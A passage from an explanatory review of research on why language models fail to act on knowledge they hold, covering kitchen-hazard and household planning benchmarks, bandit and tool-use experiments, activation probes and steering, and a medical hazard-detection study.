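Eight of the nine models dealt with more hazards than before, and the ninth did slightly worse. With the report, Qwen 3 VL 32B dealt with 71.1% of unsafe objects in microwaves, up from 0.7%. This was close to the 75.7% it had recognised as a judge. The model could therefore recognise most microwave hazards and act on them, but ordinary prompting brought out almost none of this ability.

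The other hazards fit this account less well. Across all six, the same model improved only from 19.7% to 32.5%. It recognised 82.4% of the objects on dirty floors, but the share it dealt with fell from 24.3% to 8.1% when it had the report. On burners, its success rate fell from 71.2% to 43.7%. The judge's false alarms may have distracted the robot from the real hazard, and the model may not have known what to do about objects on the floor. Giving a model the relevant fact was often not enough to change what it did.

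The experimenters also read 162 failed responses. In 55 of them, the model had named the hazard when acting as a judge but ignored it when acting as a robot. In 43 it had failed to perceive the hazard in either role, and in 42 it had reported an unrelated or non-existent one. Only 11 came from a lack of common sense, as when a model saw the spoon in the microwave and considered it safe. These counts combine runs with and without the text description, so the rate for either can't be calculated from them, but ignorance seems to have been a fairly minor cause.

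### Mistakes that surface after the plan is finished

A cook slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then chops salad on the same unwashed board. A validator that checks only ordinary preconditions would accept this plan, because each step is possible when its turn comes, but the salad could make somebody ill. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls this a *latent failure*, a term from safety engineering. An *immediate failure*, such as chopping a lettuce that is still in the fridge, breaks a precondition and would stop a robot following the plan at once. A cook who forgets to salt a soup can add the salt later, but some latent failures, such as contaminating a salad with bacteria, are irreversible.

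Lu and colleagues wrote a formal model of a kitchen to detect latent failures. The model has 77 actions and 262 objects and is based on recipes from two how-to websites. A program runs each plan through the model and records which surfaces and foods touch, so it can track contamination from chicken to cutting board to lettuce. At the end of the plan, it checks for food that is still contaminated, raw or dirty, and for appliances left on.

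Six models each wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks, which took about 27 actions on average. The prompt listed every object with its starting state and every action with its preconditions and effects. This table gives the number of plans, out of 100, with at least one failure of each type:

| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
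| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 46 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 52 | 45 |

Even the best model produced only 17 plans without a failure. The most common immediate failures were actions that violated the robot's physical limits, such as picking up an egg while already holding a bowl, even though the prompt explicitly stated that the robot could hold only one object at a time.

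Lu and colleagues sorted the latent failures into three kinds, and two people who sorted them independently mostly agreed. In the most common kind, *state propagation*, the model did not track a property such as contamination as it passed from one object to another. In *implicit precondition ignorance*, the model left out a step that recipes rarely mention because cooks are supposed to know it. In *post-goal neglect*, the model finished the dish but left the oven on or the fridge open.

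One of GPT-5.4's plans contained two of these. It had the robot handle raw bacon and then pick up bread with unwashed hands, and it never had the robot turn off the stove.

It would be surprising if GPT-5.4 did not know that raw meat contaminates hands, or that people should turn off a stove after cooking. But Lu and colleagues did not ask the models about any of this, so SIMMER gives no rate at which models ignored facts they had. The name "implicit precondition ignorance" even suggests that the models lacked the knowledge. In some cases the model may simply have disagreed with the benchmark. One of the paper's examples is failing to wash dirty eggshells before cracking them, and food safety agencies generally advise people not to wash shop-bought eggs. (In the benchmark's defence, its list of objects did mark the egg as dirty.)

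Some indirect evidence that models hold knowledge they don't use when planning comes from a prompt that Lu and colleagues call *counterfactual foresight*. They told the model to check the current state, preconditions, effects and any hidden hazards before committing to each step. With this prompt, the number of GPT-5.4's plans with latent failures fell from 56 to 17, and the number of Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 29 to 20. In the bacon task, GPT-5.4 now handled the bread and cheese before the bacon and switched off the stove before serving.

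Two features of the test weaken this as evidence of unused knowledge. The prompt gave examples of hazards to watch for, including using one board for raw protein and vegetables, so it supplied some of the facts it was supposed to draw out. The comparison was also uneven, because GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort without the prompt and at high effort with it, and Claude Opus 4.6 used extended thinking only with the new prompt. The other four models kept the same settings and improved less. For example, Gemini 3 Flash went from 32 plans with latent failures to 24, and DeepSeek V3.2 from 48 to 35.

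On GPT-5.4, the prompt's two parts reduced different kinds of failure. The instructions to track the state, used alone, cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures at about 1.1. The safety checks alone halved latent failures to 0.55 and barely changed immediate ones. Tracking where everything is does not seem to be enough to make a model account for contamination. Feedback on failed steps nearly eliminated immediate failures but left GPT-5.4 with more latent ones than before.

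### Plans that work but are dangerous

Suppose someone tells a household robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. The robot could achieve the goal by putting the knife on the table or in a drawer, but the drawer keeps it out of the child's reach. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning problems of this type. The problems cover physical dangers, such as burns and spills, and social ones, such as invading someone's privacy or interrupting a church service.

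Each problem has two versions. The model receives an ordinary PDDL problem, which contains facts such as "a child is near the table" but does not say which actions are dangerous. The validator uses a second version with a hidden danger counter *d*, which starts at zero. An action increases *d* only if a given condition holds when the robot takes it. For example, putting a knife on the table increases *d* only if a child is near. A plan is safe if it is valid and *d* is still zero at the end. The validator can therefore check safety mechanically, without relying on another language model's judgment.

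Zhang and colleagues score each model in three ways:

- *Feasibility* (*F*) is the share of tasks for which the model's plan is valid.
- *Safety* (*S*) is the share for which the plan reaches the goal and triggers no danger.
- *Safety intention* (*SI*) is the share for which the plan triggers no danger, whether or not it works. To calculate this, the validator makes each action's preconditions true just before the action, so that even a broken plan runs to the end. It skips any action that does not exist.

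The evaluation covered 23 models, in the versions available in November 2025, on 1,044 tasks selected from the benchmark because they were difficult for a panel of seven models. The scores below are therefore probably lower than the same models would get on the rest of the benchmark.

| Model | *F* (%) | *SI* (%) | *F* × *SI* (%) | *S* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
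| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 99.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 50.3 | 46.8 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 53.2 | 47.2 | 25.1 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5 | 52.0 | 27.3 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5 | 41.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best planner. It produced valid plans for all but 0.4% of the tasks, but for 28.3% of the tasks those plans were dangerous. The paper gives this share as 28.7% in one place, but that figure also includes the 0.4% of tasks without a valid plan.

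The paper's main claim is that a model's safety score (*S*) is roughly its ability to plan (feasibility, *F*) multiplied by its tendency to avoid danger (safety intention, *SI*). Among the 18 open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 26.8 more points of feasibility but only 4.5 more points of safety intention. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not much more aware of danger and produce more safe plans mainly because more of their plans work.

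The first part of this is convincing, but the second depends on what *SI* measures. A working plan is safe exactly when it avoids danger, so *S* equals *F* multiplied by the share of *working* plans that avoid danger. *SI* covers all plans, so it can accurately replace that share only if broken plans avoid danger about as often as working ones. For Qwen3-Coder, only 31.5% of working plans avoided danger, compared with about 65% of broken ones. A broken plan may avoid danger just because it leaves out the dangerous step or calls it by a name that doesn't exist.

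This matters most for the smallest models. Llama 3.2 3B produced a valid plan for about one task in 200, so its 41.4% for safety intention is weak evidence of whether it understands danger. If broken plans inflate small models' scores, awareness of danger may improve with size more than the flat trend suggests.

Reasoning helped some models much more than others. DeepSeek-V3.2's feasibility rose from 51.4% to 99.3% when it could reason before answering, but its safety intention rose only from 46.4% to 56.9%. The three models that scored above 70% for safety intention (GPT-5 at high effort, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) are all proprietary reasoning models. Their developers have not published enough about their training to explain why they did better.

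#### Did the models know about the dangers?

In these experiments, Zhang and colleagues never asked the models whether an action was dangerous. A dangerous plan therefore shows that a model did not use a relevant fact in its prompt, such as the child's position, but not that it knew why the fact mattered. The models almost certainly knew that a knife can hurt a child, but many of the tasks are less obvious, such as one in which a robot adds salt to a dish without first checking how salty it is.

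A language model also drafted the danger rules. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks that passed the automatic checks, but some questionable rules seem to remain. One task penalizes a robot for pouring cleaning fluid onto a rag when it could have sprayed the television directly. The usual advice is to put a little cleaner on a cloth and never spray the screen, so a model may fail this task because it knows how to clean a television properly.

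A separate question for each task, such as "Would it be dangerous to put the knife on the table now?", would close this hole.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence of unused knowledge than the headline figures do, because it compares a model with itself. Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 tasks without changing the dangers. GPT-5-mini still produced valid plans nearly every time, but its safety intention fell by 24.4 points. The added actions could not have removed any knowledge from the model, so it seems to have stopped using knowledge that it had used when the list of actions was short. However, 50 tasks is a small sample, and a model can also avoid a danger by luck.

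### When the problem states every rule

Early work on formal planning, where the PDDL file lists every condition, can look like proof of a knowing-doing gap because GPT-4 seemed good at writing the rules and bad at following them. In a 2023 paper on building world models with language models, Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write PDDL preconditions and effects for more than 40 actions. After GPT-4 corrected errors that validators and people had pointed out, a conventional planning program used the rules to solve 48 difficult tasks. GPT-4 was much worse at writing plans itself, succeeding only about 12% of the time in another 2023 study that Zhang and colleagues cite.

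This contrast fits what Xie and colleagues noticed a year later, but it has another explanation. A conventional planner applies the rules without error and can search thousands of possible sequences. GPT-4 had to track the state and search for a plan on its own, and it could have failed at either even if it knew every rule. The rules also needed correction before they worked, so GPT-4's knowledge was good but incomplete.

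*What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024) tested the simpler skills directly. In one experiment, models read a description of a state and had to pick which of four actions was possible. In another, they read a starting state and a series of actions and had to give the state at the end. The experiments used five planning domains, including one in which a ferry carries cars between docks and one in which a robot needs keys to get through locked doors.

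GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the seven models, chose the possible action 71% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. It described the final state correctly 69% of the time. Llama 3 scored 57% and 39%, and several others did about as well as guessing on the first test. Accuracy at describing the state fell by an average of 80% as the series grew from one action to seven. Typical mistakes were describing a ball as both in the robot's hand and in a room, or a door as locked after the robot had unlocked it.

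GPT-4 was sometimes good at one of the two skills and bad at the other, which a single score for "knowing the preconditions and effects" would hide. In the domain with locked doors, it described the final state correctly 86% of the time but chose the possible action only 38% of the time. In Depots, a warehouse domain, the figures were 16% and 84%.

These results complicate the first half of Xie and colleagues' observation, that GPT-4 had the knowledge and only failed to apply it. GPT-4 may well have been able to say what an action requires in general, but when asked whether a particular state met the requirement, it was often wrong. If a model judges each step correctly with probability 0.71 and its mistakes are independent, it will get all six steps of a plan right only about 13% of the time. This is a rough guide, because choosing from a list is not the same as writing a plan, but it shows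 that models of that period could write very bad plans even when they used everything they knew.

Frontier models are now far better at planning. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat the best conventional planner overall. Some of the problems involved stacking hundreds of blocks, while a standard earlier benchmark had used at most five. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each solved all 45 tasks in a domain about collecting spanners and tightening nuts. But on tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 and an older conventional planner solved 34. The conventional programs usually finish in seconds on a single processor, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips.

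The names of actions and objects still help the models, but less than they used to. When random strings replaced the names, DeepSeek-R1 lost 64 of the 157 tasks it had solved and GPT-5 lost 53 of its 205, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost just 14. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so its memory of similar puzzles may have helped there. In the four it did not recognise, it lost only seven tasks in total.

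DESPITE supports the same conclusion for short plans. Its typical task needs about five actions, and the best reasoning models found a valid plan for more than 99% of the tasks in the difficult set. When these models are given all the preconditions and time to reason, they rarely break one in a plan of that length, and their dangerous plans came from conditions that nobody had stated.

The SIMMER results look inconsistent with this, since GPT-5.4 broke a stated precondition in 74 of its 100 plans. Part of the difference is probably due to the model's low reasoning effort and to the plans being about five times as long. With high effort and the foresight prompt, the number fell to 38, which is still high. Similar failures occur outside SIMMER. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026) reports that the four models it evaluated mostly ignored preconditions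 and missed the goal, even though the problems needed only 2 to 30 actions.

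## Evidence from the model's own calculations and activations

In the SafetyALFRED kitchens, the judge and the robot had different prompts, and for some models this difference seems to explain part of the gap. An experimenter can avoid this problem by having the model write down what it knows and act on it in the same response, or by reading the knowledge from the model's activations while it chooses an action.

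### A correct calculation, then a different choice

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a bandit problem, in which the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a row of buttons. Each button gives a random reward around a fixed average that the model doesn't know. If the model always presses the best button so far, it may never find a better one, but trying other buttons may bring little reward.

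A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. It gives each button a score, which is the button's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the player presses it. The player then presses the button with the highest score. The training examples in the paper use a simple version:

score = average reward + √(1 / number of presses).

Suppose the green button has given an average reward of 0.54 over four presses, and the red one gave 0.30 on its only press. Green scores 0.54 + 0.50 = 1.04 and red scores 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.30. The rule chooses red because a single press is weak evidence of the button's usual reward. An unpressed button has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

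Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran it on 64 bandit problems and counted a calculation as correct if it gave the right button the highest score. The model's calculations were correct 87% of the time (an appendix gives 89%). When the calculation was correct, the model pressed the top-scoring button only 21% of the time and made a "greedy" choice 58% of the time, pressing the best-scoring button among those it had already tried.

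The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%. The figures roughly agree if 21% and 58% are shares of all decisions, which would make them about 24% and 67% of the correct calculations. Either way, the model failed to follow at least three quarters of its correct calculations.

This is a clearer demonstration than the kitchens, because the right answer was already in the model's own text when it chose, and the instructions told the model to follow it. But the greedy errors must have come only when at least one button was still untried. Once a player has tried every button, the greedy choice and the UCB choice are the same, and Schmied and colleagues count it as optimal. A model that avoids a new button at one step faces the same decision at the next, so a single habit could account for dozens of errors in one game. When the experimenters made the model try every button first, it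 did nearly as well as the UCB rule.

The two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, were also trained by reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning and then pressed a button, and training made reasoning that led to higher rewards more likely. This narrowed the gap between each model's reward and the reward from always pressing the best button. With ten buttons, the share that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing a button it hadn't tried before raised the share from 50% to 70%.

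The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. This is plausible, since the gap was largely a failure to try new buttons. However, the paper compares correct calculations with choices only for the 27B model without this training, so the evidence is indirect.

### Naming the right tools and using them

The gap may be smaller in reasoning models, because they have had much more training of this kind. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and reasoning models on 1,076 tasks that involve tools such as search engines and databases. Each model listed the tools a task required without using any, and in a separate run did the task with the tools available. The paper's *directional gap* is the share of tasks on which the model listed the right tools but used the wrong ones, minus the share on which it used the right tools but listed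 the wrong ones.

On the 310 tasks that always need a tool, the gap was 42.58 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 points for the reasoning version.

The directional gap is the same as subtracting one accuracy from the other, so it can hide unused knowledge. The paper also gives the counts needed for the conditional measure. This table shows how often each model listed the right tools and, in brackets, how often it then failed to act accordingly:

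| Model | Tool always needed | Tool needed for part of the task | No tool needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary | 97% (45%) | 4% (93%) | 8% (22%) |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96% (4%) | 6% (65%) | 25% (81%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 96% (47%) | 35% (95%) | 41% (82%) |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 93% (22%) | 82% (90%) | 94% (41%) |

Qwen3's large improvement holds only for tasks that always need a tool. When no tool was needed, the reasoning version recognised this more often than the ordinary one, but usually used a tool anyway. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 44.51 points even on tasks that always need a tool. On the mixed tasks, GPT-5 had the largest gap of all 18 models, at 72.55 points.

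Many of these "wrong" actions did little harm. GPT-5 used the right set of tools on only 9% of the mixed tasks but completed 63% of them. Looking up a fact one already knows is wasteful, but it is much less harmful than leaving the burner off. Li and colleagues also used a general list of things that language models cannot do, such as fetching live data, to decide which tasks need a tool. A weaker model may have good reason to use a tool for something a stronger one can do alone.

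### A key, a locked door and a goal

Both of these experiments rely on what a model writes, whereas the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues uses both a model's choices and its activations. The model, OpenAI's small open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step, it received a text map of the whole grid, was told whether it had the key, and chose to move left, right, up or down. If it moved into a wall, it stayed where it was.

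The experimenters recorded 3,194 decisions. For each one, they also had the model choose from the same map without reasoning, to compare its choices and activations before and after reasoning.

To judge a move, the researchers needed to know the model's beliefs and goals. They measured its beliefs with probes trained to read the agent's position, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. Together, the probes give a probability *q*(*s*) for every possible state *s* of the grid.

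For wants, they worked backwards from the model's behavior, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that the model tends to choose moves that lead to states it values, and looked for the values that best explained its moves. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*, and *g* is the value of a state, the assumption is

P(*a* | *s*) = exp *g*(*T*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp *g*(*T*(*s*, *a*′)),

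where the sum covers all four moves *a*′.

#### Splitting a bad move into two parts

The *regret* of a move is how much less value it leads to than the best move would have. The experimenters calculated it for each state the agent might be in and averaged the results using the probabilities *q*. They then split this average, Δ, into two parts. Writing E for an average over *q*, and *a*\* for the move the model made:

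*R* = maxₐ E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))] − E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*\*))]

*I* = E[maxₐ *g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))] − maxₐ E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))]

Δ = *R* + *I*

*R*, the *belief-action gap*, is the value the model lost by not making the best move given its own uncertain belief. *I*, the *value of information*, is the further value it could have gained by knowing the state exactly.

Suppose the probe gives a 75% chance that the agent is in cell A and a 25% chance that it is in cell B. From A the key is upwards, and from B it is to the right. The other two directions are blocked and worth less. The inferred values of the resulting states are:

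| Move | If in A (75%) | If in B (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 6 | 2 | 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 |
| Right | 2 | 10 | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 |
| Best move in each cell | 6 | 10 | 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7 |

The model moves right, but given its belief, moving up is the better choice, so *R* = 5 − 4 = 1. An agent that knew its cell would average 7, so *I* = 7 − 5 = 2. The total regret is 3. If the model moved up instead, *R* would be zero, but *I* would still be 2, because no move can make up for not knowing the cell.

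#### What changed after reasoning

These are the averages over all 3,194 decisions:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap *R* | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information *I* | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

*R* made up about 69% of the regret before reasoning and 46% afterwards. The decoded belief also became less precise. On states outside their training data, the probes identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the model's actions became more consistent with its beliefs, though its representation of the grid did not become more precise.

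This may be right, but a vaguer belief can lower *R* without any change in behavior. In the worked example, a probe that put all its probability on cell A would give *R* = 6 − 2 = 4 for the same move to the right. With the 75–25 belief, *R* is only 1, and the rest of the loss disappears or moves into *I*. The inferred values have a similar problem, because they come from the model's own moves. They predicted 45.2% of new moves after reasoning, up from 29.2% before, and a better fit tends to reduce *R*. On states new to the probes, total regret fell only from 0.700 to 0.670.

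The decoded belief may also differ from what the model had worked out. The probes read activations only at the last three tokens (words or parts of words) before the action. By then the model had usually chosen a move, so those activations may no longer have encoded its position.

Another result does not depend on the inferred values. In a smaller set of decisions, the experimenters interrupted the chain of thought at many points. Each time, they checked which move the model preferred and asked it six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, and at least one answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six answers were right both before and after the switch.

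So the model often made its choice worse while describing its surroundings correctly. But the questions did not cover the route to the goal, so some of these cases may be failures of search.

#### Changing the text and changing the activations

To find out what controls the move, the experimenters gave the model the map from one decision and part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Although the model could see the whole map, it gave an average probability of 60–67% to the move that the inserted reasoning had led to, and only 13–17% to the move it had originally made on that map. Explicitly telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the move in only 5.8% of cases.

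The experimenters added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. This changed the model's preference every time when it had given less than 70% probability to the move it would eventually make, and 62.5% of the time when it had given that move at least 95%. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

Editing the activations had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

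The inserted text told the model what to do, whether correctly or not, so its influence shows that the model follows its reasoning text closely. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to close the gap with a prompt, but it doesn't show that a prompt can bring out a fact the model was ignoring.

### When a probe can read a fact that the model may not use

Researchers train a probe on examples labelled with the right answers, so the probe itself learns how to get from the activations to the answer. Activations also contain much of the information in the prompt. If a prompt mentions that the burner is off, a probe can probably recover this fact, even if it doesn't affect anything the model does later.

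Changing the activations that carry the fact is a better test, but the result is ambiguous if the output stays the same. Researchers may have edited the wrong part of the activations, or the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

#### Valid moves in Blocksworld

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, probed for preconditions directly. Their main test domain was Blocksworld, where a robot arm builds stacks by moving one block at a time. The arm can pick up a block only if it is holding nothing and the block has nothing on top. They trained some copies of Gemma 2 9B on efficient plans from a conventional planner and others on random sequences of valid moves, all with three to five blocks.

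The probes distinguished valid next actions from invalid ones almost perfectly in every copy. To see whether the probabilities that the model assigned to actions made the same distinction, the experimenters stopped each test plan at a random step and checked whether every valid next action had a higher probability than every invalid one. This was true for 80% of plans in the copies trained on random moves, but only 9% in those trained on efficient plans.

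The gap here is between what a probe can read and how a model ranks actions it was not going to take. It is not a large gap between knowing and doing, because practically all the plans that the second group wrote were valid. Those copies gave almost all the probability to the action they were about to take. Their training had rewarded them for predicting the planner's choice and did not require them to rank the alternatives.

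The results for larger problems are closer to a real knowing-doing gap. With ten blocks, only 10% of the plans from the copies trained on efficient plans were valid. Probes could still separate valid from invalid actions well across problems with six to ten blocks. However, Emami and colleagues analyzed activations only from valid plans, so we can't tell whether the information about which actions were valid was still there at the step where a plan went wrong. They also did not test whether the models used this information.

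#### Deciding when to use a calculator

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) decided whether a tool was necessary separately for each model and question, instead of using a fixed list of tasks that need tools. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got the answer wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. They tested four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available and on 817 factual questions with a search engine available.

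The models either skipped a tool they needed or used one they didn't need on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions. Llama 3.2 3B needed the calculator for 2,085 problems but did not use it for 1,559 of them (75%). Qwen3-8B used it for 1,526 problems that it could reliably solve alone.

Cheng and colleagues used one set of probes to detect from the activations whether the model needed a tool, and another to detect whether it was about to use one. On arithmetic, both usually worked fairly well. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the directions for needing and using a tool were almost at right angles at the point where the model produces its next word. This suggests that the signal for needing a tool had little effect on the decision to use one.

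The angle is weak evidence by itself, because two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles unless something links them, and noise in the probes' training also pushes the angle toward 90 degrees. In a more convincing test, the experimenters forced a tool call whenever the probe for need detected a need and blocked the call otherwise. Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic problems the probe had not trained on, and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions.

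So the activations contained information that would have improved the decision. It is less clear whether the models knew their own limits. Long sums and large numbers are harder, so a probe could do well on arithmetic by detecting the length of the sum. When the experimenters asked the models directly whether they needed a tool, the answers had little to do with their actual needs. Llama 3.1 8B said it didn't need one for any of the factual questions.

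The experimenters also changed the models' behavior by pushing activations along the direction for using a tool, which corrected between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, depending on the model and the type of mistake. Such edits can therefore work well, and the grid edits may have failed only because Okcu and colleagues did not find the right direction. Cheng and colleagues report only a correlation for the direction that represents need.

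### Hazards in patients' messages

The largest gap between activations and output comes from a medical study, *Interpretability without actionability*. Researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B a set of 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A probe of the model's activations scored 98.2%, while the model's written answers flagged 65 of the hazards (45.1%). The study's 53-point figure for this gap mixes two scales.

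The probe's score is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures only how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones. Suppose a probe gives three hazardous cases scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and three harmless ones 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Its AUROC is 100% because every hazardous case scores higher than every harmless one. But if the rule is to flag any case that scores above 0.5, the probe detects none of the hazards. A detection rate depends on the cut-off, and a model that flagged every case would have a detection rate of 100%.

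There are two rough ways to put the figures on the same scale. The first is to calculate an AUROC for the model's answers. For yes-or-no answers, this is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that the model correctly leaves alone. The model left 84.4% of harmless cases alone, so its AUROC is (45.1 + 84.4) / 2 ≈ 65%, which is 33 points below the probe's. The second is to set the probe's cut-off so that it raises as many false alarms as the model did. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the probe would then detect about 97% of hazards, compared with the model's 45.1%. This gap is about as large as the one the paper reports, so mixing the scales does not necessarily exaggerate the gap.

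How the experimenters counted the model's answers matters more. They searched each answer for set phrases, and the search missed advice addressed to a third person, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. An improved search raised the detection rate from 45.1% (65 hazards) to 72.9% (105 hazards), so the model had flagged about half of the 79 hazards it seemed to miss.

The probe's score may also overstate how well it detects hazards. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that could only tell the physician's writing from the patients' would reach an AUROC of about 83% without detecting any hazards. Probes on the model's third layer, out of 28, scored 95.4%, nearly as high as the best layer. Activations that early still closely reflect the prompt's words, so wording may explain much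 of the result.

The experimenters then tried to make the model use the information the probe had detected. They first identified 3,695 features of the activations that were associated with hazards and held the strongest 20 at the levels typical of cases the model had flagged. This changed the verdict on none of the hazards. The most successful method pushed the activations towards those of the flagged cases. At high strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 apparent misses but lost four of the 65 correct detections. Some of the 19 may only be changes in phrasing, since the model had already flagged about half of the 79 in words that the original search did not recognise.

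## Why the knowledge does not reach the plan

A probe can show that a model's activations contain a fact, but not why the model fails to use that fact when it plans. Researchers have proposed several explanations. More than one may be right, perhaps for different kinds of mistake, but they lead to different predictions about which prompts should help.

### A short distance outweighs the missing car

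The car wash question contains a conspicuous detail, the short distance, that favours walking. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues tested whether this detail simply outweighs the hidden constraint. They gave seven open-weight models the question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The models didn't write an answer. The experimenters added the word "Final:" after each question and calculated

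*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

so a positive score favours walking. For comparison, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

A constraint can shift a decision or settle it. In this invented example, the brackets show the probability of "walk" if the model can only choose between the two answers:

| Distance | Coffee shop | Car wash, if the constraint shifts the decision | Car wash, if the constraint settles it |
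|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | +5 (99%) | +2 (88%) | −4 (2%) |
| 1 km | +2 (88%) | −1 (27%) | −4 (2%) |
| 5 km | −1 (27%) | −4 (2%) | −4 (2%) |

In the middle column, the constraint lowers every score by three points. The model has taken the car into account but still recommends walking at 10 metres. In the last column, the distance no longer matters.

All seven real models resembled the middle column more than the last. Li and colleagues tested three errands that require the car (the car wash, a petrol station and a tyre shop). In all 21 combinations of model and errand, the scores followed a curve similar in shape to that of the coffee shop scores, with a correlation of at least 0.80. The car wash scores averaged 2.0 to 10.1 points lower than the coffee shop scores, depending on the model. In the six models that usually failed, this difference was too small to favour driving until the car wash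 was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But its score also fell as the distance grew, and it was right mainly because its baseline preference for walking was weak. Its score was only +0.9 even for a coffee shop 10 metres away.

Two further results support this explanation. When the experimenters blanked out the distance in the car wash question, every model moved towards driving. They also tested 14 models, including proprietary ones such as GPT-5.4, on 19 scenarios with a misleading detail. The models' written answers were right 70.0% of the time when the detail was strong, 76.1% when it was medium and 84.3% when it was weak.

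The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because two curves that both fall with distance will usually correlate well even if one is much flatter than the other. In the published scores, the displacement also varied with distance for some models. Qwen3-8B's score for the tyre shop was 12.8 points below its coffee score at 10 metres, but only 3.2 points below on average. The constraint therefore had an unusually large effect at short distances, where it was most needed, which is a step towards settling the decision. Because the models had to answer immediately, the scores don't show what the models would choose after reasoning.

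A model can also choose correctly while distance still affects its scores, if the constraint shifts those scores enough. In a similar test about carrying a heavy purchase home, four of six models made the right choice at every distance, although their scores still varied with distance.

If this explanation is right, a prompt should help if it makes the model give more weight to the constraint or less to the misleading detail. Deleting "50 metres away" might help as much as adding a reminder about the car. But a prompt that makes the model favour driving in general would lower both curves, and the model would then also tell someone to drive to the car wash when they only want a gift voucher.

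### The answer comes before the fact

One explanation is that a model writes its answer one token at a time, so if the answer starts with "Walk", the model has committed to that advice before writing anything about where the car is. Another is that models often can't use a stored fact until they have written it down.

The best evidence comes from *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) controlled all of their models' training data. They generated biographies of 100,000 imaginary people, giving each person's date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models on five differently worded versions of each biography. The models could then recall nearly all the birth dates and 98% of the subjects.

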